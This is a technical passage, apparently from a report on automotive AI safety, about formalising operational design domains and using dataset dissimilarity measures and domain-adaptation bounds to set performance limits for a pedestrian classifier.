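Engineers want software to check thousands of recordings against an ODD, so the ODD must be written in a fixed format. ASAM, an industry association that standardises data formats for vehicle development, released version 1.0.0 of one such format, OpenODD, on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). It defines a data model that users can write in several forms, including spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format of indented lists. Volkswagen has begun to use OpenODD. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a Volkswagen engineering manager described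 its implementation at MOIA America, the group's autonomous-driving affiliate, at a 2026 seminar.

The ASAM concept paper that preceded the standard explains several of the choices behind such a language. Numerical attributes must have units, and every situation must be classified as either inside or outside the ODD. The writer must also choose whether attributes that the ODD leaves out are allowed (permissive mode) or not (restrictive mode). The small ODD above does not mention fog, so the car may drive in even the densest fog in permissive mode, but in no fog at all in restrictive mode. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language (2025)* considers only the restrictive mode, which seems the better default for a safety document because an oversight then reduces when the car can operate instead of exposing pedestrians to an untested condition.

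An ODD in this form can be checked by a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) automatically translates YAML descriptions into a solver's language. The solver can then detect contradictions within the ODD and check whether the current conditions around a vehicle fit it. In the paper's parking example, the ODD requires a curved space longer than 12 m and excludes snow-covered ground on the road's shoulder, and the solver correctly finds that a 13 m space on a snowy shoulder doesn't fit. Checking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, up to 5,000, even for an ODD with 1,000 variables.

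The solver answers only yes or no, so it gives the same result for rain at 7.7 mm/h and rain at 77 mm/h, which both lie outside the small ODD. That is enough to decide whether the car may drive, but dissimilarity bands also require a measure of how far the conditions are from the ODD.

### From the ODD to the dataset

An ODD is a promise about conditions, and the maker needs images to support it. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a 2026 doctoral proposal, sets out five steps from one to the other. Applied to the pedestrian classifier, they look like this:

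1. Describe the ODD in ordinary language, for example "town roads, day and night, in up to moderate rain".
2. Pick out the dimensions that matter, here light, rain and speed.
3. Write a formal list of the permitted scenarios. The table above gives five permitted combinations of light and rain.
4. Examine the existing dataset along the same dimensions.
5. Remove images that the ODD does not need, and collect the ones that are missing.

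Full scenarios in Rabe's scheme also describe how the car and the surrounding road users may move. A "support" function links each scenario to the images that show it, and three properties of a dataset follow from this link. A dataset is complete if it covers the ODD, and its support is sufficient if each scenario has at least a minimum number of images. The third property is whether the images represent the ODD without bias.

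Suppose the maker has 200,000 training images that cover all five permitted combinations, but only 40 are from roads below 1 lux. The set is complete, but its support is insufficient if each scenario needs at least 1,000 images. The maker can collect more images of dark roads or remove these roads from the ODD. If the maker later lowers the rain limit to 2.5 mm/h, it can also use the link between the ODD and the data to find every image and test result that depended on the old limit.

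The recording vehicle needs a rain gauge and a light meter, or access to equivalent local measurements, because the label "rain" alone does not show whether rainfall was above or below 2.5 mm/h.

Sufficiency and representativeness can also conflict. If dark roads make up 1% of driving, a representative set of 20,000 images has only 200 dark ones, and raising that number to 1,000 makes the set unrepresentative. When a requirement sets a separate limit for each condition, sufficiency matters more. The maker can reweight the results afterwards to estimate the average miss rate on the road.

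Rabe expects the pruning in step 5 to shrink datasets substantially while preserving performance, but the tests on three public driving datasets (KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes) are still planned. Pruning also changes the reference dataset R. If the maker deletes images of heavy rain because the ODD excludes it, test images of moderate rain may lie further from the images that remain in R.

Combinations of attributes are a bigger problem than single attributes. Five attributes (light, rain, fog, road type and speed) with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Four test sets can include every level of every attribute once, so a checklist would show full coverage with 1,020 combinations untested. The untested combinations matter because, as Mallak and Maalouf found, the effects of single changes do not simply add up.

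A carefully chosen plan can include every pair of levels in sixteen cells, so that darkness appears with each level of rain, fog, road type and speed. It still leaves most three-way combinations untested, such as a wet, unlit road in fog.

Testing all 1,024 cells with 1,000 pedestrians in each would take about a million annotated pedestrians, and random driving would not supply them evenly. If the rarest level of each attribute occurs 5% of the time, and the attributes are independent, all five rarest levels coincide in about one image in 3.2 million. Weather attributes aren't independent, so some rare combinations will be more common than this and others will be impossible. Rabe removes the impossible ones with logical rules, but many real but seldom photographed cells remain. A measured distance from the training data could help to choose among them, because it may show that two cells are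 nearly the same for the camera.

### The human description and the camera's data

A more basic problem than empty cells is that people write the ODD in terms such as rain and road type, whereas the classifier receives arrays of pixel values. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the ODD distribution, which covers properties of the world such as how often it rains or how many cyclists are about, from the sensor-data distribution, which covers what a particular sensor produces under those conditions. A camera and a lidar on the same car share an ODD distribution, but their data have almost nothing in common.

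A mismatch can arise in the ODD distribution or in the image distribution. Moving the car to a country with unfamiliar road users changes both. Replacing the camera or changing its image-processing software changes only the images. After a camera replacement, every image could be unlike the training data even though the car has stayed within its ODD, and checks of rain, light or speed would not detect this.

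Images from outside the ODD can also be close to the training data. For example, an ODD may confine the car to a mapped area, and the street just beyond the boundary often looks like the street just inside it. The car still has to stop at the boundary, perhaps because the maker has no map or permit for the area beyond, but the classifier would probably work normally there.

Adding detail to the ODD narrows the gap but does not close it. According to Abrecht and colleagues, nobody can list every property of the world that affects the data, and the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. They recommend using the ODD to plan where and when to record, and recording on real roads so that the data include details no one specified. A test track in the rain would satisfy the small ODD's limits, but it would lack the shop windows, umbrellas and reflections of a wet high street.

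*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid's position paper for the SAFECOMP 2024 conference, argues that a more precise operational design domain, more unusual test cases and more training data will at best close a few gaps, and may create false confidence. Engineers can build a physical component for a temperature range and use a simple sensor to check that the temperature stays within it, but a neural network has no comparable range in human terms. The paper gives the example of a detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus.

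One proposal is for engineers to probe the trained network to find the conditions in which it actually works, compare these with the human description of its operating conditions, and look for ways to handle the differences. They would retrain the network only when a difference poses a severe risk and has no better remedy, partly because retraining can change the conditions in which the network works and invalidate the safety measures designed around them.

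The paper has no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. One obstacle is translating what they learn about the network back into terms that a safety engineer can use. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle. This example is ambiguous because a fuller human list of road users might also have exposed the weakness. Two other cases support their premise better, because in both a human description of the conditions was a bad guide to performance. Transfer was poor between the two pedestrian datasets with similar cameras and locations, and the traffic-sign system missed fewer signs at night than by day.

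### Reconstructing an ODD from data

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center derive the ODD from recorded operation, which avoids one weakness of human descriptions. They treat each recorded condition as a point with one coordinate per parameter. For the pedestrian classifier, the coordinates might be rain, light and speed.

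The method first merges records that are identical within the instruments' resolution, and each remaining point becomes an anchor. Around anchor xᵢ it places a bell-shaped function called a kernel. With a single parameter, the kernel is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2wᵢ²),

where wᵢ is its width. The value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. The overall affinity of a condition x combines all N kernels:

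α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

Several nearby records together raise the affinity, but never above 1. For example, two anchors that each contribute 0.5 give an affinity of 0.75. The kernel widths come from the typical gap between neighbouring anchors. Anchors in well-recorded regions get wide kernels that bridge the gaps, and isolated anchors get narrow ones.

If the maker knows of conditions outside the ODD, the method shrinks the most influential kernels until the affinity of those conditions is below a chosen limit. It then uses held-back records to set a threshold, and a condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches that threshold. If the allowed error rate is 10%, for example, a new condition of the same kind as the records has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly excluded.

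The main advantage of the kernel method is that the region can have any shape. The convex hull, a simpler method, draws the tightest boundary without dents around all the data. In the small ODD, this boundary would include part of the forbidden corner where darkness meets moderate rain, because conditions on both sides of it are permitted. Christensen and colleagues measured this effect in an aircraft collision-avoidance problem by removing a region from the ODD. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in the removed region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples of excluded points.

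The main validation used artificial shapes and two collision-avoidance datasets, one for vertical manoeuvres with 622,110 anchors and one for horizontal manoeuvres with 385,925. The true ODD was known in both cases. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside it. But at the calibrated threshold the method recognised only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of either. The 10% budget applies to new conditions that resemble the records, not to the whole ODD, so it is consistent with these rates.

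This caution could needlessly restrict where road vehicles operate. A maker with few recordings of wet nights would get an ODD that leaves them out, even if the car handles them well. More dangerously, unsafe conditions that appear in the records stay inside the ODD, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, because the method finds where data exist, not where the system is safe. They did not test it on driving data, or on conditions that had shifted since the recording. Results in a sparse five-parameter example also depended heavily on the kernel width.

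The affinity could provide the measure of distance that a yes-or-no ODD lacks, and Christensen and colleagues suggest using its gradual decline for early warnings. In the vertical dataset, however, the decline was steep. Only about 4% of the test conditions inside the ODD had affinities between the lowest level examined and the threshold of 0.9923. Nearly all the others were clearly accepted or had almost no affinity. Dissimilarity bands on this scale would need considerable recalibration.

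The method also operates on parameters that people have chosen. It can show that darkness and rain rarely occur together in the records, but it does not use the pixels, so the affinity of every condition stays the same if the maker changes the camera.

### Measuring departure in attributes or in data

Someone writing a performance-dissimilarity requirement has to decide whether D should measure distance in ODD attributes or in data. The first would compare the rain, light and other conditions of a test set with those of the reference dataset. The second would compare the images themselves, or the features a network extracts from them.

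Attributes are easier to regulate, since an authority can measure them without anyone's training images and the figures mean the same for every manufacturer. Testers can plan a session around them, and when a system fails, the manufacturer knows which condition to work on or exclude. But attributes are hard to combine into a single distance, because someone must decide how many millimetres of rain equal a given loss of light. ISO's taxonomy doesn't settle this, since it gives all attributes equal importance, and the right equivalence depends on the camera and the network. Mallak and Maalouf counted the factors that changed, which avoids the decision only by treating night and moderate rain as equal steps.

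Distances computed from the data can detect a new camera, an unusual road surface or a combination of conditions that nobody listed, but they may be hard to interpret. A slight change in colour balance could produce a large distance without affecting the miss rate, and a manufacturer told that its test set is at a distance of 0.6 may not know what to photograph next.

For the requirement defined here, D should be measured from the data, and the ODD should determine which test sets the maker has to assemble. Each set would come from one cell of the ODD, such as unlit roads in light rain. Two cells might fall in the same dissimilarity band, and a cell might need splitting if its images from two towns lie at very different distances. If a permitted cell lies beyond the last band, where the requirement sets no limit, the maker would have to collect training images from it, show that another safeguard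 covers it, or remove it from the ODD.

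## What a dissimilarity measure must satisfy to be used in a requirement

*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews 118 ways to compute a distance between two datasets and rates each against 22 criteria, such as whether it can compare datasets of unequal size and whether public software exists for it. None of the criteria concerns how closely the distance follows a classifier's performance, which is what matters most in a performance-dissimilarity requirement. Such a requirement therefore needs its own list of conditions. The table assumes a measure D that runs from 0 to 1, with the bands of the pedestrian example, and its pass marks are illustrative.

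| Condition | Test | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero for two samples of the same distribution | Split one dataset at random into halves, compute D between them, and repeat 100 times | at least 95 values below 0.05 |
| Rises with the strength of a known degradation | Add fog, blur or darkness to a dataset at ten strengths and compute D at each | rank correlation of at least 0.95 for every degradation |
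| Same performance at the same value, whatever the kind of shift | Collect night, fog and foreign test sets with nearly equal D and compare their miss rates | miss rates within 5 percentage points |
| Needs no labels and no knowledge of the classifier's errors | Shuffle the labels and compute D again | no change |
| Stable at realistic sample sizes | Draw many subsets of 500 and 1,000 images from one large test set | values within 0.03 of the full set's |
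| Reproducible by an assessor | Have two laboratories compute D from the same files | agreement to within 0.01 |
| Hard to game | Ask a team to move D by editing images without affecting the miss rate | movement of less than 0.05 |

### Unchanged data and steadily worsening data

If two samples of the same daylight streets can lie 0.3 apart, a manufacturer may get the looser limit of the second band by luck. Many textbook distances have this problem when applied directly to images. Two sets of photographs almost never share an identical image, so a formula that compares how often each exact image occurs almost always gives the maximum distance. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* that the Hellinger distance, which they use, has a form of this problem, because any continuous distribution lies at distance 1, the maximum,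 from a finite sample. A usable measure must first group or smooth the images.

Consecutive frames of driving video are nearly identical, so a random split by frame puts near-copies in both halves and makes the test too easy. Testers should assign whole recordings to one half or the other.

Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) provide a procedure for the degradation test in *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*. They apply a transformation of adjustable strength to every image in a dataset, average the detector's score at each strength, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between strength and average score. The coefficient is 1 if the average score rises at every step and −1 if it always falls. They preferred this coefficient to the average slope because averaging can hide the lack of any relationship, and because a steeper response isn't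 necessarily better.

One of the four variants of the measure in *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Model Performance via Anomaly-Based Dataset Dissimilarity Measures* clearly fails, because its dissimilarity tended to stay the same or fall as rotation increased. Its coefficients for rotated images were −0.03 in one set of trials and −0.60 in another. A requirement based on that variant could set a stricter limit for badly tilted images than for slightly tilted ones.

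The coefficient depends only on the order of the values, so a high coefficient is not sufficient. A measure could jump to 0.9 at the first trace of mist, rise only to 0.95 in dense fog, and still have a coefficient of 1. All fog would then lie above the last band. Testers should also check that the values spread over the range the bands cover.

### One limit for different kinds of shift

The performance bound g(d) sets one limit for each dissimilarity d, so test sets with the same dissimilarity should be about equally hard for good classifiers. Suppose a fog set and a night set both have a dissimilarity of 0.4, and good classifiers typically miss 6% of pedestrians in the fog set and 20% in the night set. A limit of 8% would fail even good classifiers at night, while a limit of 22% would pass a classifier that misses far more pedestrians in fog than good ones do. Counting changed conditions,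 as Mallak and Maalouf did, fails for this reason.

This is probably the hardest condition to meet. Testers can check it only for the shifts they have thought of and the networks they have available, so they should repeat the comparison with several network designs. If one kind of shift is an exception, a standard could give it a separate curve, but that would be a partial return to thresholds for named conditions.

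D must also be computable without labels or knowledge of the classifier's errors, or the requirement would be circular. This rules out the measures in Stolte and colleagues' review that compare datasets by how well various learning algorithms perform on them. Avoiding labels is also a practical necessity, because images from cars in use arrive without them and a manufacturer needs to know which band the images fall in before anyone has annotated them.

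The ban on labels prevents a measure from detecting a change in labelling, and Stolte and colleagues count properly accounting for labels in a measure's favour. A measure may still use the classifier's own confidence scores, which require no labels, but these are risky because neural networks are often confident when they are wrong.

### Small samples, assessors and manufacturers

Test sets for rare conditions are small, which causes problems for a popular family of measures. These use a second network, a discriminator, trained to tell which dataset an image came from, and take its success as the distance. With 200 images of dark roads and millions of parameters, the discriminator can memorise the images and appear to separate even two halves of the same dataset. Scoring it on held-back images solves this problem but leaves fewer images for both training and scoring. Some estimates also shrink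 steadily as the samples grow, so the requirement should fix how many images testers use to compute D.

An assessor must be able to reproduce the manufacturer's figure independently. Stolte and colleagues credit a measure as free of tuning parameters only if the user has nothing to choose, because even recommended default settings leave some doubt. A standard can be less strict because it can prescribe the settings, but it must prescribe all of them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a case in which the same pair of datasets has two drastically different distances depending on one setting, the type of classifier used to define the distance.

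To calculate any dissimilarity measure, the assessor also needs access to the reference dataset or some summary of it. If the reference is the manufacturer's training data, the assessor may have to run the calculation on the manufacturer's premises. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) raise a similar objection to neuron coverage, a way of judging test sets by the parts of a network they activate, because testers need the network's internals or its training data.

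A looser limit at higher D gives manufacturers a reason to make test sets look more dissimilar than they are. A small date stamp in the corner of every test image lets the discriminator separate the two datasets perfectly, which raises D to its maximum without changing the miss rate. A different level of image compression could accidentally have a similar effect. Independent testers can limit this by keeping the original files and processing both datasets identically before computing D.

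### Which metric axioms matter

A distance between distributions is a metric if it is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, has the same value in either direction (symmetry), and is never greater than the sum of the distances by way of a third distribution (the triangle inequality).

A performance-dissimilarity requirement needs only half of the first property, that identical distributions have zero distance. The converse, that zero distance implies identical distributions, would require D to detect every difference, including differences in the shapes of clouds, when it only needs to detect those that affect performance.

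Symmetry is unnecessary because the reference dataset and the test set have different roles, and it can even be a drawback. Suppose half the training images show day and half show night, and a test set contains only night images of the same kind. A symmetric measure such as the total variation distance puts the two sets 0.5 apart, largely because the test set lacks daylight images, even though the network was trained on plenty of night images. A measure of how much of the test set lies outside the training data would be close to zero, so the strict limit would apply, as it should.

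The triangle inequality isn't necessary either if testers can compare each test set directly with the reference, but it is useful when they can't. Suppose a standard includes a common dataset C, the manufacturer shows once that C lies 0.3 from its training data, and an assessor finds that a test set lies 0.1 from C. If the measure is a metric, the test set must be between 0.2 and 0.4 from the training data, and the assessor can apply the limit for 0.2, the stricter end, without seeing the training images. The Hellinger distance is a metric, so it would allow this reasoning.

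### The total variation bound

Testing every kind of road and weather is expensive. If a small D guaranteed a small change in error, a manufacturer could prove compliance for whole regions of the ODD from a few tests. Learning theory does contain such guarantees, and the simplest uses the total variation distance. For two distributions of images P and Q, this is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of images:

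TV(P, Q) = max over all sets B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

Let A be the set of images that the classifier labels wrongly. Under a covariate shift the correct labels stay the same, so A does too. The classifier's error rate is P(A) on the old distribution and Q(A) on the new one. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set, so the two error rates can't differ by more than this distance. If the old error rate is 1% and the distance is 0.05, the new error rate is at most 6%.

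A distance of 0.05 could arise if the share of night-driving images rose from 10% in the original set to 15% and nothing else changed. If the classifier gets 0.5% of day images and 5.5% of night images wrong, its overall error rises from 1% to 1.25%. The bound allows 6% because it has to cover a classifier that fails on all the added night images and on none of the day images they replaced.

The bound becomes much looser as the distance grows. If a new camera gives every image a slightly warmer tint, the distributions of old and new images may not overlap. The total variation distance is then 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%, even if the tint doesn't affect the network's output. Images of unlit roads and daylight streets also barely overlap. For most of the shifts that worry safety engineers, the bound is correct but hardly limits the error rate.

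It is also a guarantee about the error rate over all inputs, whereas the pedestrian requirement limits the miss rate. If one image in ten contains a pedestrian, 5 extra errors per 100 images could all be missed pedestrians, which would raise the miss rate by 50 percentage points. Comparing only the images that contain pedestrians would avoid this, but someone would have to label the pedestrians first.

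Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, state a version with twice the total variation distance, which would give 11% in the example, plus a term for any difference in the correct labels. They identify another drawback, which is that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions.

### A distance based on what classifiers can do

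To avoid both problems, Ben-David and colleagues replaced total variation with a distance that ignores differences no relevant classifier could detect. Let H be a class of classifiers, such as all those obtained by varying the parameters of one network architecture. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some set of images, and the probability of that set may differ between the two distributions. The HΔH divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in H. Half the divergence therefore ranges from 0 to 1, like total variation.

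For a classifier h in H, with source error ε_S(h) on the training distribution and target error ε_T(h) on the new one, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The term λ is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in H could achieve. If no classifier in H can do well on both distributions, λ is large.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. On the new distribution, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the new distribution exceeds their disagreement on the old one by at most half the divergence. On the old distribution, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on the new distribution is therefore at most its error on the old one, plus half the divergence, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors on the two distributions.

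Unlabelled images are enough to estimate the divergence. An engineer marks every training image 0 and every new image 1, then searches the disagreement sets of H for the discriminator that best separates the two datasets. If the best one misclassifies 45% of each dataset, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.45 − 0.45) = 0.2. With a source error of 1% and a λ of 2%, the target error is then at most 13%, before adding an allowance for the finite samples.

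That allowance is very large for neural networks. It depends on the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 500, 10,000 images from each distribution and 95% confidence, the formula adds about 4 to the error bound, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the allowance below 0.2 would take about 6.6 million images from each distribution, and 500 is a very small VC dimension for a modern detector.

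Even with unlimited data, the bound would usually be loose, because the divergence is a maximum over all pairs of networks in H, including many that no one would train. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes. The distance between any two datasets is zero if H contains only classifiers that give every image the same label, and it amounts to total variation again if H contains every possible classifier. A large network is close to the second extreme. Finding the best discriminator is also computationally intractable in most cases, and an engineer who uses a weaker one will underestimate the distance, which is an error in the unsafe direction.

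λ is a more basic obstacle. It includes errors on the new distribution, so nobody can calculate it without labels from there. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the most relevant case, and for pedestrians in moderate rain that seems reasonable, since people can label both wet and dry images correctly and a large network could probably learn to. In dense fog at night, where even annotators are unsure what an image shows, it is a much weaker assumption. The bound has lasted nonetheless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still recommends it as the cleanest mathematical way into the subject.

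### Certificates within a Hellinger ball

Weber and colleagues avoid λ and the class H altogether by certifying one particular network. Their distance between distributions with densities p and q is the Hellinger distance,

H(P, Q) = √(½ ∫ (√p − √q)²),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A Hellinger ball of radius ρ around P contains every distribution within distance ρ of it. If the classifier's error rate on P is ε, then its error rate on every distribution in the ball is at most

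ε + 2C√(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε), where C = √(ρ²(1 − ρ²)²(2 − ρ²)).

The middle term contains the standard deviation of the error, which is small for a classifier that is rarely wrong. The last term allows for the part of the new distribution that P gives little information about. Both terms approach zero as ρ does. The formula holds only up to a maximum radius, which is about 0.95 for an error rate of 1%.

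In the example where the share of night images rises from 10% to 15%, the Hellinger distance is about 0.054 and the certificate allows an error rate of up to 3.1%. This is roughly half the 6% allowed using total variation, but still well above the true rate of 1.25%. For the same classifier, the certificate allows 25% at a Hellinger distance of 0.3 and 54% at 0.5.

The method treats the network as a black box and needs only its errors on a sample from P, so it works for networks of any size. Weber and colleagues applied it to a large classifier on ImageNet. Earlier certificates, based on the Wasserstein distance, required limits on how sharply a network's output can change, and these limits are very hard to compute for large networks.

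The certificate's tightness depends on the shift. In one experiment, the training set had green digits from 0 to 4 and red digits from 5 to 9, and the network learned to rely on the colour. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. The certificate was quite tight, as expected for a shift that is nearly the worst possible. If a network is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones, the formula gives the exact error rate. For 100,000 random changes in class frequencies, the certificate stayed well above the actual errors, because it has to cover every distribution at a given distance and a random change is seldom the worst one.

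The certificate has no practical use in a road-vehicle requirement until someone can measure the distance ρ. Weber and colleagues could calculate it in these experiments because they had set the class frequencies or mixing proportions themselves. For a covariate shift between real sets of images, unlabelled data would in principle be enough to estimate it, but Weber and colleagues describe this estimation as largely an open problem.

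### What images alone cannot reveal

A concept shift, such as giving scooter riders their own class, can raise the error rate while every distance between the input distributions stays at zero. A valid bound based on these distances needs a separate term for concept shift, which Tian (2024) calls posterior drift in *Lecture 2*, and computing that term requires labels. Weber and colleagues' certificate covers concept shift if ρ is the distance between the joint distributions of images and labels, but computing ρ then requires labels too.

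The problem remains even if the labels are assumed to stay the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which inputs are points on a line. Training points, all labelled 0, lie at odd multiples of a small spacing ξ, and target points, all labelled 1, lie at the even multiples in between. No point appears in both datasets, so none changes its label, and the shift counts as a covariate shift. The classifiers in H split the line at a threshold. For this class, the distance between the datasets is only ξ, which can be arbitrarily small, but the classifier that is best on the training points is wrong on nearly all the target points.

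The HΔH bound still holds in this example because λ is close to 1, and the total variation bound holds because that distance is exactly 1. Neither bound helps someone who has only the unlabelled points. The example is artificial, but driving data resemble it in that a camera almost never records the same image twice. The statement that no image has changed its label is therefore weak, because it is nearly impossible to contradict.

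Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target* that more unlabelled data helps in some circumstances, but that the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. The number of possible camera images is extremely large.

These are worst-case results, so a measure may still predict performance well on real roads, which only experiments can settle. But the results do mean that a low D can't replace a labelled test. A performance-dissimilarity requirement can still be used, because D only selects the limit and testers still measure the classifier's performance against it. A manufacturer can't cite a theorem to justify skipping the test for part of the ODD where images are close to the training data.

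### Measures taken from the tested network

Two networks trained on the same data may use different features. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) analyses a case in which two features each separate the classes perfectly in the source data, but only one still works in the target data. On the road, the features might be a pedestrian's outline and the pavement under their feet. A network that relies on the outline will still work in a country where people walk in the road, but one that relies on the pavement will not. A distance between the images is the same for both networks, so it can't predict both results.

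This is the main argument for computing D from the tested network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for each image. Activations reflect what the network responds to. If a pedestrian network does not respond to the sky, an unusual sunset changes many pixels but few activations, and the test set correctly stays in the strict band. Incorvaia, Hond and Asgari used this approach. They record the activations for each image, compress them, and score how anomalous they are compared with those for the training data. *MixMOOD* (2020), a paper on choosing unlabelled data for training, instead calls for a measure that takes little compute, is independent of any model, and is available before training.

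The main objection is that a network can't register a change to which it does not respond. Zhao and colleagues take the extreme case of a network whose features are the same for every image. Any distance between any two datasets is then zero. As they admit, such a network would also fail on its training data, so no one would be fooled for long. Their other example is harder to dismiss:

- The source inputs lie between −1 and 0 on a line. The lower half has the label 0 and the upper half the label 1.
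- The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with the labels the other way round: 1 in the lower half and 0 in the upper half.
- A feature map adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, so that both fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly.

The features of the two datasets now have identical distributions, so the distance between them is zero. But the correct labels are opposite at every point of the interval, so a classifier that uses these features and labels every source input correctly gets every target input wrong. A simple classifier could have classified both datasets perfectly from the original inputs, but the feature map discarded the information that distinguished them. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly concludes that discarding information can bring two datasets closer while adding an error that no one can observe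 without labels.

How much this matters depends on how engineers use the measure. In a labelled test before release, a network that misses pedestrians in fog and registers no change would have a D near zero, so it would face the strictest limit and fail. Failing to register the change is therefore harmless in that test, but it is dangerous when no labels are available. For instance, a manufacturer might check images from cars on the road and wrongly conclude from a low D that they resemble the training data.

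In a labelled test, the danger is that an oversensitive network gets a looser limit. Suppose two manufacturers test on the same fog images. One network's activations barely change, giving a D of 0.15, while the other's change greatly, giving 0.6. The robust network then has to meet the limit for familiar data, and the fragile one only the much looser limit for unlit roads and dense fog. A requirement should not reward fragility, and a manufacturer could exploit the looser limit by calculating D from whichever layer of the network reacts most strongly.

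Engineers can also lower the distance, D, deliberately. In domain-adversarial training, one part of a network learns features that prevent another part from distinguishing two datasets. This is usually done to make the network perform equally well on both, but it lowers D even when that aim isn't achieved. Every retraining also changes the activations, so a software update could move a test set into another band although neither dataset has changed. Differences in network architecture also make D harder to compare between manufacturers. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that the robustness of all the detection scores they tested depended partly on the classifier's architecture.

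A better choice for setting the limit is a fixed feature network that is published in the standard and not trained by any manufacturer. It would give every assessor the same D for the same pair of datasets, and it would compare images by content instead of pixel by pixel. It may also miss some differences, so it must pass the degradation tests for fog, darkness and blur before anyone relies on it. The tested network's activations remain useful as a second measure. If D for a batch of road images is 0.6 with the fixed network and 0.05 with the tested network, the tested network is either robust to the change or unable to detect it, and the manufacturer should have some of those images labelled to find out which.

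## Candidate measures and how well they predict performance

No published measure appears to predict a pedestrian classifier's miss rate across the kinds of shift that matter on the road. The best evidence for such predictions comes from small images of digits and everyday objects that researchers blurred, darkened or rotated by known amounts. Fewer results come from driving data, and most of those concern something other than a miss rate.

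### Neurons outside their usual range

The measures from White and colleagues and their successors use the activations of the network under test, extending an idea from software testing. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed judging a test set by how thoroughly it exercises a network. Its criteria record each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, divide that range into sections, and count how many sections the test images reach. They also count the neurons that the test images push outside the range, and this count is the one relevant to dissimilarity.

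One version, the fractional neuron region distance, takes three steps:

1. Run every reference image through the network and store the lowest and highest value of each neuron.
2. Run a test image through the network and count the neurons whose values lie outside their stored range.
3. Divide by the number of neurons, and average over the test set.

If a test image pushes an average of 30 of 1,000 neurons out of range, the distance is 0.03. The calculation takes one pass through the network per image. A manufacturer could also give an assessor the stored ranges and keep the training images private.

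However, a range does not show gaps in the training values. If a neuron's training values were all close to 0 or close to 10, the measure still counts a value of 5 as familiar. A single unusual training image can also widen a range permanently.

Xu-Darme and colleagues, who include one of the measure's developers, tested it with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on photographs of birds, cars and assorted objects. The table gives the rank correlation between degradation strength and measured distance. This correlation should be close to 1.

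| Degradation | Assorted objects | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation up to 180° | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Darkening | −1.00 | −0.31 | −1.00 |
| Blur | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The measure tracks noise perfectly, but it wrongly rates images as closer to the training data when they are blurrier or darker. This happens because blur and darkness weaken the activations, which moves them further inside their ranges. On the bird photographs, a second network architecture gave the same result for blur and a worse one for darkening (−0.98). A measure that rates darker images as closer to daylight training data is unsuitable for a requirement about driving at night.

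It was also poor at telling datasets apart. With a network trained on cars, it rated a car photograph as more familiar than a photograph from the assorted set in only 45.5% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Using the network's confidence in its top answer instead ranked 96.7% of the same pairs correctly. But with ResNet50, that confidence was only weakly related to the level of noise, so it isn't a safe replacement.

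### Anomaly scores

*Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Model Performance via Anomaly-Based Dataset Dissimilarity Measures* replaces the ranges with histograms:

1. Run the images through the network and record the activations of a fixed selection of neurons.
2. Compress the activations by principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a smaller set of uncorrelated ones, called components.
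3. Build a histogram of each component from the reference data. Find the bin in which a test image falls, and score the image by adding up log(1/height) over the components, with the tallest bin of each histogram given a height of 1.
4. Average the scores over the test set.

An image that falls in the tallest bin of every histogram scores 0. With base-10 logarithms, falling in a bin one hundredth as tall as the tallest adds 2 to the score. Scoring an image again takes roughly one pass through the network, since compression means the histogram step needs little computation.

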